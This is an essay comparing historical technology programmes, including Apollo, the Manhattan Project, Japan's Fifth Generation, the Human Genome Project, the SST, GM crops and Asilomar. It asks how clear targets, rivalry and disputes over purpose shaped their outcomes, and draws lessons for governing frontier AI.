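| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | President Roosevelt, after scientists warned him | Fear of a rival, which set both target and pace | Nazi Germany | First test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered |
| Apollo (people on the Moon) | President Kennedy, on Vice President Johnson's advice | The wish to win, then the target | Soviet Union | Landing in July 1969, within the deadline |
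| Fifth Generation (computers that reason) | Japan's trade and industry ministry | The target, with a ten-year plan | American computer industry | Working machines by 1992, but little demand for them |
| Human Genome Project (the sequence of human DNA) | Two US government agencies, with foreign partners | The target, with a 15-year plan | None at first, then the company Celera from 1998 | Finished in April 2003, two years early |

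### Apollo: a race that America could win

In 1959, before any president had told NASA to hurry, its planners already had a Moon landing as a goal, according to a history published by the agency. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* says the project had a name and study contracts with three aerospace firms before it had a commitment from Congress or the president.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. President Kennedy still put off a decision on a Moon landing because it was estimated to cost more than $20 billion, as *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* recounts. A week later, during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, he called in Vice President Johnson. Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, asked whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation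 of Space Program*, replied eight days later that a lunar landing, possible by 1966 or 1967, was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

The rivalry with the Soviet Union came before the target, and Kennedy's advisers picked the Moon largely because the Soviets were not too far ahead in the race to get there. It was still an unusually good goal, because it specified what had to be done, who would do it and by when, and anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had succeeded. NASA later told Congress that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, not hugely more than the figure that had at first deterred Kennedy.

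Apollo did not depend on public enthusiasm. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that a majority thought Apollo was worth the cost at only one point in the 1960s, the July 1969 landing, when 53 per cent did. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 per cent thought the government was spending too much on space. Launius concludes that the government went ahead for pragmatic Cold War reasons and the public merely went along with it.

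Safety was part of the target, since Kennedy had promised to return the astronauts "safely to the earth". But a fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed the three crew members of Apollo 1, and NASA then flew no astronauts for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft. It had time for the delay because Kennedy's public deadline, the end of the decade, was two or three years later than Johnson's estimate. With less slack, NASA would have had to choose between meeting the deadline and making the repairs. NASA was still racing the Soviets, though, and in December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon earlier than planned, partly because of reports that they might get there first.

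### The joint expedition that never happened

Kennedy tried more than once to make the Moon landing a joint goal with the Soviet Union. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), in 1961 he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that their countries go together. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then made disarmament a condition.

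On 20 September 1963 Kennedy went further and proposed "a joint expedition to the moon" at the UN General Assembly. He had practical reasons as well as peaceful ones. Costs were rising, and advisers had told him a joint programme would let him relax the deadline, according to another article in Smithsonian Magazine.

Soviet officials did not take up the offer. Some historians think Khrushchev suspected a ploy to open up Soviet society. The speech was also poorly received at home, where most observers took it to mean that the United States could not meet its deadline or no longer wanted to pay for it, according to trade press coverage from the time in Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes a backlash among Kennedy's supporters in Congress. Kennedy died two months later, and in December Congress barred NASA from spending its budget on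 a joint landing with any other country without congressional consent.

The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo* considers whether Kennedy was already retreating from the lunar goal and concludes that nobody can know. But Congress's reaction to the idea of a shared landing fits the way he had chosen the target. Legislators had paid for a programme in which America could win, and a shared landing would have removed their main reason for paying. The two countries stayed hostile even though both were aiming for the Moon. American and Soviet crews did eventually dock their spacecraft in orbit in July 1975, six years after the race to the Moon had ended.

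After the Moon landing, NASA had no agreed next aim. Gallup found soon afterwards that 39 per cent of Americans favoured an attempt to land people on Mars and 53 per cent opposed it. A government task group proposed a space station, a lunar base and a Mars expedition, but President Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle. NASA cancelled its last planned Moon landings, and its share of federal spending fell from about 4.4 per cent in 1966 to 1 per cent in 1975. The original target had specified only what NASA should do by 1970, and any goal that can be completed has the same weakness.

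### The Manhattan Project: a target that outlived its reason

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had a much better reason to hurry than Kennedy did. They believed that Nazi Germany might build one first and would not hesitate to use it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, June 1945) called this fear "the compelling reason for creating this weapon with such speed".

By then the reason for the project had gone, because Allied investigators in Strasbourg had found papers in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the project's laboratory in Los Alamos, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds at that point.

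In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls his shock at a dinner in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat wrote this down some 40 years later and didn't vouch for the exact words, so it is weak evidence of official policy, but better evidence that people inside one programme could have quite different ideas of what the bomb was for.

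His account of why others stayed is more useful. Many were curious whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

Secrecy made it harder for doubters to act together. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons for leaving, and Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who shared his view therefore could not learn that he had left because of it.

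### What the Franck Report argued

James Franck and six other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished their report on 11 June 1945, about five weeks after Germany surrendered. They argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, and they meant the argument to hold whether or not the reader thought international control of nuclear weapons was possible.

1. Suppose that countries can agree to control nuclear weapons. The main obstacle is lack of trust. A surprise attack would destroy trust, because other countries would doubt that a nation which had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon really wanted to ban it.
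2. Suppose instead that an arms race is inevitable. The race will begin in earnest the morning after the first demonstration. The United States would need five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, so it gains by letting others start late and without knowing for certain that the bomb works.

Franck and colleagues preferred to demonstrate the atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. But rivals would also learn from a demonstration that the bomb worked. If effective international control was not possible, the better policy was to keep the bomb secret.

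The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and some people thought Congress and the public would want a return on it. Franck and colleagues replied that the United States had large stocks of poison gas it had not used, so Americans could accept that some weapons are only for extreme emergencies.

The report changed little. Ten days earlier the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). On 16 June the committee's Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work before the bomb was used and inviting suggestions for cooperation, but it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive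 force.

Momentum was only part of the reason the project continued. The war with Japan was still killing thousands of people, and officials had a military reason to want it over. But this was a new purpose, and nobody had to justify the project again from the beginning. The laboratories and factories that Roosevelt had approved as protection against a German bomb were nearly ready to deliver a bomb for use on Japan, and work would continue unless someone decided to stop it.

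Franck and colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

### The Fifth Generation: a target that created rivals

Roosevelt and Kennedy chose targets in response to a rival, but a target can also create rivals, as Japan's Fifth Generation project shows. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the project in 1982 to develop computers that would reason from stored knowledge, using programming based on formal logic and many processors working in parallel. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, over a decade.

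The method and the timetable were clear, but the end point was less so. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, complained in a note kept in the online archive SAILDART (1983) that the phrase "knowledge information processing" was vague and "non-committal about specific performance". The programme still alarmed people abroad, apparently because it had a large budget and a deadline.

American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The US Defense Department also began a large programme, partly to meet the Japanese challenge, according to a 1992 *New York Times* story reprinted in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The programme, called the Strategic Computing Initiative, included work on self-steering tanks and spent about $1 billion over ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project.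 Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* credits the project with prompting the European Commission's ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey Programme.

American alarm about the project seems to have rested partly on a misreading. Garvey's *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* describes the project as open to the world, free of military influence and aimed at public goods, with no plan to sell anything. But many American experts presented it as a threat to their country's dominance in computing, and policymakers believed them. The fear had some basis, because Japan did hope to lead in computing, and openness about the research did not reassure rivals who were worried about what would follow it.

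By 1992 the project had built five models of parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. But the computer industry had moved in another direction, and the technical approach that looked wise in 1982 no longer matched what manufacturers wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The *New York Times* wrote that Japan's ability to stick to a plan, usually considered a strength, had become a liability.

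Treleaven judges the project more favourably. He considers the plan itself the most valuable part, because it brought experts together to build a consensus on the future of computing, and he thinks Europe learned from it how to get universities and companies to work together. The project also trained many engineers. But a government could have had most of these benefits without committing itself to one kind of machine for ten years.

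### The Human Genome Project: target before speed

The Human Genome Project comes closest to putting the target ahead of speed. No rival was threatening to finish first when its two American sponsors, the NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy, published their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*, in April 1990. The plan set out to map human DNA and eventually determine its full sequence, at about $200 million a year for roughly 15 years.

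The plan broke this aim into checkable goals, such as developing methods that could sequence DNA at $0.50 per base pair (one "letter" of the genetic code) and sequencing 10 million base pairs of human DNA in long continuous stretches. The agencies promised to review the goals every year. They replaced the first plan early, in 1993, because progress had been faster than expected. By October 1998 laboratories had sequenced 291 million base pairs from humans and other organisms, against a goal of 80 million. Unlike the Fifth Generation's managers, the project's leaders kept their original aim and changed their plans for reaching it as the technology improved.

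The plan also made the study of ethical, legal and social questions one of its goals. An encyclopedia entry, *Human Genome Project*, puts this research at 3 per cent of funding, which would be about $90 million of a $3 billion budget. Researchers were funded to identify problems and develop policy options, but they had no power to delay the sequencing. Despite this early funding, the law lagged behind the science. Congress did not ban health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds until 2008, five years after the project ended.

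### The Bermuda rules

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and administrators from five countries met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put longer stretches of human DNA sequence online as soon as possible, preferably every day, and would not try to patent the raw sequence. Scientists normally released their data only after they had published a paper.

Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the practice of publishing sequences at once to biologists who studied a small worm and had long shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Its effect on patents made the practice more controversial. Immediate publication made it much harder for anyone to patent a gene whose function nobody yet understood. It could also rule out patents on real inventions in the many countries that, unlike the United States, did not give inventors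 a year after publication to apply.

Some scientists objected on grounds of quality. The geneticist Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, thought that laboratories needed more than 24 hours to check whether a machine had been working properly. Germany's objection was commercial, because its research ministry let a group of companies see new data three months before the public.

In March 1997 the leaders of the American effort wrote to the German ministry that keeping this policy would mean Germany was not taking part in the project. A leading German scientist threatened to refuse his own grant. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had lifted the restriction for the sequencing laboratories, and it later found no patents it could trace to the policy. Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and let its scientists follow the rules without formally adopting them.

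The rules worked because two funders, America's National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing and could exclude anyone who refused to comply. Compliance was still loose, and in 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months, for technical reasons. But data came out far sooner than it would have through journals, and everyone could see who was falling behind.

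### How Celera changed the date

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and his partners announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years and for much less money. Celera planned to patent some discoveries, charge for access to its databases, and release data every three months. When critics compared this schedule with the Bermuda rules, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (quoted in Kabata and Thaldar, 2023, *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*).

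The public project reacted quickly. The Wellcome Trust put in more money, and the project's leaders concentrated the work in five large centres. They moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added an interim target, a rough draft with gaps. The new dates were due partly to competition and partly to much faster sequencing machines that had just become available. One manufacturer supplied these machines to both sides, and its parent company also backed Celera.

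The public project kept its data policy. At a congressional hearing in June 1998, some members wondered whether taxpayers still needed to fund it. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, defended it by pointing out that it released its data daily, while Celera would not and could stop releasing data whenever its shareholders wished. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that daily release helped save the project. If its leaders had copied Celera's secrecy to keep up, they would have lost their best argument for public funding.

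The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project finished in April 2003, though scientists did not close the last gaps in the sequence until 2022.

### What clear targets did to speed, safety and rivalry

All four programmes had clear targets and worked fast, but they also had large budgets, and it is hard to separate the two effects. The economist Richard Nelson argues that such programmes succeed when the problem is mainly technical and solving it doesn't set powerful groups against each other, which may also explain part of the success. The genome project is the best comparison because its target stayed the same when a rival appeared halfway through, in 1998. The project was already ahead of its goals by then, so a clear target was enough to produce steady progress without a race. The rival then helped to bring the finish forward by two years. The Fifth Generation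 is a warning that working fast achieves little if the target fixes a method too early.

How well each programme handled safety depended on what it counted as success. NASA's target included bringing the astronauts home, so pausing crewed flights after the Apollo 1 fire served that goal. The genome project's leaders would not have counted a secret sequence as success. Manhattan Project scientists checked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not, but the target of building a bomb did not cover when to stop or how to use it. For AI, this favours writing safety into the target over promising it in a separate document. A developer that has agreed to build "superintelligence that outside evaluators can reliably control" has not succeeded if it builds superintelligence they cannot reliably control.

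Clear targets did little to reduce rivalry. Kennedy's target came from a rivalry and then blocked his attempt to end that rivalry. Japan's target led other governments to spend more than they had planned, and a clear target for AI might do the same. The American bomb gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. Countries cooperated well only on the genome, where one country lost little if another also had the sequence and the main funders could shut out anyone who broke the rules.

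Frontier AI has neither advantage at present. Governments and companies expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain power over others, and no pair of funders pays for 90 per cent of the work. The nearest equivalents to the genome funders' threat are control over advanced chips and access to large markets. Governments could use either to enforce a shared rule, but they would have to agree on the rule first. The United States, which has the most control over chips, has so far used that control mainly to stay ahead of China.

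## Programmes whose purpose was disputed

Scientists on the genome project largely agreed that the sequence was worth having, and argued more about patents and publication dates. There is no such agreement about advanced AI. It is more like technologies whose value people disputed while others were already developing them, such as the American supersonic airliner and genetically modified (GM) crops. The laboratory methods behind GM crops are a third comparison, because scientists agreed on safety rules for them before anyone had settled what the methods were for.

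### An airliner designed to beat Concorde

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the government would help pay for a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had taken options on six of them. Kennedy said the money was needed "to maintain this Nation's lead in long-range aircraft". As with the Moon landing, he chose a goal meant to put the United States ahead of a rival.

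*The Supersonic Transport*, a 1970s case history, describes how this made the job harder. Concorde's makers could use aluminium, the standard material. The American aircraft had to cruise at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound. Friction at that speed would heat the surface so much that Boeing, which won the contract, would need titanium, which is more expensive and harder to work. Yet the aircraft had to cost no more to operate than ordinary jets.

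The government knew about the main objections from the start. Its studies had covered engine noise and sonic booms, the explosive sounds a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole flight path. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Kennedy named three reasons to redirect or end it: technical problems that nobody could overcome, poor economics, and booms that disturbed the public too much.

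By 1969 Boeing had given up on wings that changed position in flight, because the machinery was too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the programme, then accepted a much larger aircraft.

| | Kennedy's goal, 1963 | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 lb | 750,000 lb |
| Boom while cruising (pounds per square foot) | Below 1.5 | 2 |
| Boom while accelerating | Below 2 | 3.5 |
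| Airport noise | No louder than existing jets | As loud as 50 jumbo jets taking off together |

The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a confidential review of the programme, made the comparison with jumbo jets. He put the SST at 125 decibels and the limit for new jumbo jets at 108. Each increase of 10 decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, so a gap of 17 means about 50 times as much. Garwin told Congress that each time Boeing missed its specifications, the FAA wrote easier ones.

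### How Congress stopped it

In 1964 the FAA tested public tolerance of sonic booms by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, weaker than Kennedy's goals allowed. At the end, 73 per cent of residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people had complained, and nearly 5,000 had filed claims for damage such as broken glass. The FAA stayed optimistic and continued to base many of its sales forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

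Organised opposition in the United States began only in March 1967, when the physicist William Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it in his spare time and sent newsletters to about 4,000 members.

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner programme in 1969. Garwin's panel recommended ending government support. The other review, by senior officials, found that people would consider the noise intolerable and that the threat from Concorde wasn't materialising. All three of Kennedy's conditions for reconsidering the programme had been met, but Nixon continued it because he wanted the United States to lead the world in air transport. Kennedy hadn't given anyone outside the administration the job of deciding whether the conditions had been met. The Statement on Superintelligence also sets conditions, for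 lifting its proposed ban, without specifying who would decide whether they had been met.

The final decision therefore fell to Congress, which had approved the money easily for years. Washington State, the home of Boeing, had two powerful senators who could trade favours for votes, but this stopped working once the SST became a national issue in the 1970 election campaign. The Senate rejected the funding by 52 votes to 41 in December, and by 51 to 46 on 24 March 1971. The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reports that an attempt to revive the programme lost by 58 to 37 that May. The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the programme.

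Historians differ over what defeated the American supersonic transport. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, mainly credits anger about sonic booms, while *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress mainly had better uses for the money. The two explanations are connected, because public opposition to the noise also weakened the business case. It led the administration to promise not to allow supersonic flights over the United States, which left airlines with fewer routes on which the aircraft's speed would be useful.

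The SST's opponents didn't need to agree on much else. Fifteen prominent economists published statements against the aircraft, including Milton Friedman, who wanted a much smaller government, and John Kenneth Galbraith, who wanted a larger one. Bannon and Hinton could likewise support the same ban on superintelligence despite their differences.

### Why Concorde survived

Britain and France continued with Concorde. Their 1962 treaty had no withdrawal clause, so when a new British government considered cancelling the project in 1964, it risked a legal claim from France. The treaty held the partners to a shared target after one of them had doubts, which is what supporters of binding AI agreements want, but the project was a bad investment.

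Concorde worked well technically and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Only British Airways and Air France ever operated it as their own, with 14 aircraft between them. Development cost more than £1 billion, several times the original estimate, and ticket sales never came close to repaying it. The United States had joined the race to build a supersonic airliner in 1963, and it was probably better off for losing. People who cite a rival as a reason to build something faster should first ask whether what the rival is building is worth having.

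### GM Nation?

Most consultations on AI have asked how a chatbot should behave. In 2003 the British government sponsored a debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops at all. Campaigners had destroyed trial crops and the "mad cow" crisis had damaged trust in official science, and an advisory body had then urged the government to "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view" about GM crops.

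Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe the design. They were the debate's official evaluators, although the organisers had no money to pay them. It began with nine workshops, eight of them for people with no involvement in the issue, whose concerns shaped the questions. The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July, and had three parts:

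- **Open meetings.** Six national events drew about 1,000 people. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 more meetings, and voluntary groups held over 600. McCarthy, a journalist who covered the results, counted 675 in all. About 20,000 people attended.
- **A website and feedback form.** The official report counts 36,557 completed forms, about half of them submitted online.
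- **Ten closed groups.** Organisers recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population, leaving out anyone already involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members studied the subject in between. The organisers described these groups as a control, a check on whether the volunteers at open meetings were typical.

On the forms, 54 per cent of people said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and only 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances, according to the extract from the official report in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Members of the closed groups were less certain. Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* explains that they also didn't want farmers to start growing the crops soon, but preferred delay to a permanent ban. After two weeks of study they were more convinced of the possible medical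 benefits and more worried about the risks.

The groups had only 77 members, so they could show how opinions develop but not how common each opinion was in the country. A survey was better suited to that. Just after the debate, MORI interviewed 1,363 people chosen to match the population and asked them about the same statements that had appeared on the forms. The table gives the share who agreed, with the survey figures taken from MORI's *GM Food*.

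| Statement | Feedback forms | MORI survey |
|---|---|---|
| We don't know enough about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers, through cheaper food | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment, through fewer chemicals | 14% | 44% |

Volunteers and the wider public agreed that little was known about GM crops but disagreed about whether the crops might do some good. In the survey, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. Anyone who relied on the volunteers' forms would have missed this last group, the largest, and collecting more forms would not have helped because undecided people had little reason to fill one in. Companies and campaigners who invite the public to comment on AI online should expect the same bias.

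### What the government did next

On 9 March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced that Britain would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape under the methods tested in its farm trials, but would accept one type of GM maize under strict conditions. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, she based these decisions on what the trials had shown about effects on wildlife. When an opposition MP asked what the point of the debate had been, she replied that nobody had intended it as a referendum.

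Another minister told MPs in May that the public response "has shaped our response", as Hansard records. Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had only a minor influence on the policy, with no clear link between the two. Beckett planned to make the GM industry pay for any compensation to other farmers and to require rules for keeping crops apart. Both plans addressed worries that people had raised, but the government might have adopted similar rules anyway, since its advisers had also proposed some.

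These conditions mattered more than the approval. On 31 March the maize's owner, Bayer CropScience, abandoned its plans to grow it in Britain, blaming government constraints for making the crop "economically non viable" (CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*). Beckett expected no planting before spring 2005, and the crop's existing European consent ran out in October 2006, so Bayer could have counted on two growing seasons at most. Opponents of GM crops got much of what they wanted, though the debate had given them no power to demand it.

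The debate had other faults. A parliamentary committee called it "an opportunity missed" in *Conduct of the GM public debate*, partly because the government's scientific and economic reviews and the trial results came out too late to inform it. The debate's budget was about £500,000. Michael Meacher, environment minister until that June, told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

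A larger budget would not have fixed the mismatch between the question people discussed and the one ministers answered. On the forms, 93 per cent agreed that profit drove GM technology more than the public interest did. That objection concerns the technology's purpose, so counting weeds and insects in a maize field could not resolve it.

### Asilomar in 1975

Scientists faced an earlier form of this problem at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers wrote a set of principles in 2017. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes might escape from a laboratory. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments.

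About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February and reached broad agreement in less than four days. They sorted experiments by risk and matched each level with precautions, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside. The pause could then end for most research. The US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into official guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

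The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) gives the meeting's aims as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with "potential biohazards". The aims did not include discussing what genetic engineering should be for. Leaving that question out probably made agreement much easier, whether or not the organisers did so for that reason. Scientists who hoped to cure disease and scientists who hoped to get rich all needed safe laboratories and wanted to resume their research.

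The agreement gave scientists time and helped them keep most of the control over their own research. Congress never passed any of the bills it considered. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* describes a public outcry and threats of regulation that were still troubling Berg in 1977, so California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering* gives the agreement too much credit for heading off a public backlash.

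The Asilomar meeting postponed questions about ownership, profit and which organisms to alter, although commercial interest was already growing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Biologists meeting for a few days could hardly have settled such questions for everyone, so postponing them was reasonable. But by the time Britain held its public debate 28 years later, companies had invested heavily in GM crops and many people no longer trusted them.

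An agreement on AI limits could postpone the dispute over ends in the same way.

### The Moon and the ghetto

In a 1977 book, Richard Nelson asked why a country that could put people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city districts. Nelson thought some problems were much easier to solve through organised research than others, so the common answer that governments don't try hard enough was incomplete.

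In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) contrasts medicine, which has learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases, with schooling, where methods have improved little. A vaccine works in much the same way in every clinic, researchers can soon tell whether it prevents the disease, and people agree that the disease should be prevented. The effects of a teaching method depend on the teacher and the class and may take years to appear, and parents disagree about what school is for.

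This helps explain why Apollo succeeded without steady public support. Its engineers could test each part, and people who thought it a waste of money lost only their share of the cost. The SST looked like a similar engineering problem, but millions of people would have had to live under its flight paths. GM crops raised conflicts over who would profit and whether neighbouring farms could stay free of them, and no improvement in the seeds would remove those conflicts.

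AI poses both kinds of problem. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text or solves problems, change it and try again. Deciding how to share the wealth AI creates is more like reforming schools. If Nelson is right, work on the first kind of problem will tend to advance faster than work on the second, even if everyone involved means well. That is a reason to start early on the second.

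### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time they do, businesses and habits have grown up around it and change is expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control as "often in tension with each other".

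The SST fits only the second half of this argument. Officials already knew about the noise and the poor economics in 1963, when stopping would have been cheap, and went ahead because they feared falling behind. But the FAA, Boeing and the senators from Washington State soon had a shared interest in continuing. Congress could still stop the programme because no airline yet flew the aircraft and no passengers depended on it.

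Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The rules that followed Asilomar are a good example, because they began strict and became looser as evidence came in. Loosening rules is much easier than imposing strict ones on an industry that has grown up without them. Concorde's treaty, by contrast, made changing course expensive before anyone knew whether the aircraft would sell.

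Frontier AI presents both halves of the dilemma at once. It is becoming harder to control because businesses and governments already depend on it, yet its largest effects are still to come and nobody can describe them with confidence. Waiting for more evidence would allow that dependence to grow.

### Seven programmes compared

The table codes the four programmes from the previous section alongside the three disputed technologies.

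| Programme | Who chose the aim | Target before speed? | Rivalry | Dispute over purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | President | No | Strong | Weak until 1945 | Target met |
| Apollo | President | No | Strong | Moderate | Target met |
| Fifth Generation | Ministry | Yes | Weak at first | Weak | Machines worked, few buyers |
| Human Genome Project | Public agencies | Yes | None until 1998 | Weak | Target met early |
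| American SST | President | No | Strong | Strong by 1970 | Cancelled |
| GM crops in Britain | Companies, subject to government approval | No | Commercial | Strong | One crop approved, none grown |
| Recombinant DNA | Individual scientists, with no common aim | No common target | Moderate | Postponed | Research resumed under safety rules |

Setting the target first worked well for the genome but badly for the Fifth Generation. Strong rivalry produced two famous successes and one expensive failure. The clearest pattern is that both technologies whose purpose was strongly disputed fell short of what their backers wanted. But this could be chance, because the Fifth Generation also fell short, and two programmes picked at random from the seven would both be among the three disappointments one time in seven. Failure may also have caused some of the dispute, because people argue more about a project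 that is going badly.

Some of the codes are debatable. NASA's planners wanted a Moon landing before Kennedy did, for instance, so another reader might decide that Apollo's target came first. The three new cases are as famous as the first four, so the table still leaves out ordinary programmes.

The biggest limitation is that none of these technologies was as general as AI. A supersonic airliner only carries passengers, so Congress could reject it without giving up anything else. The same AI model can help design an aircraft, alter a crop or teach a child, so people may want it for one purpose and fear it for another. Unlike a supersonic airliner, a model can also help engineers build a more capable successor.
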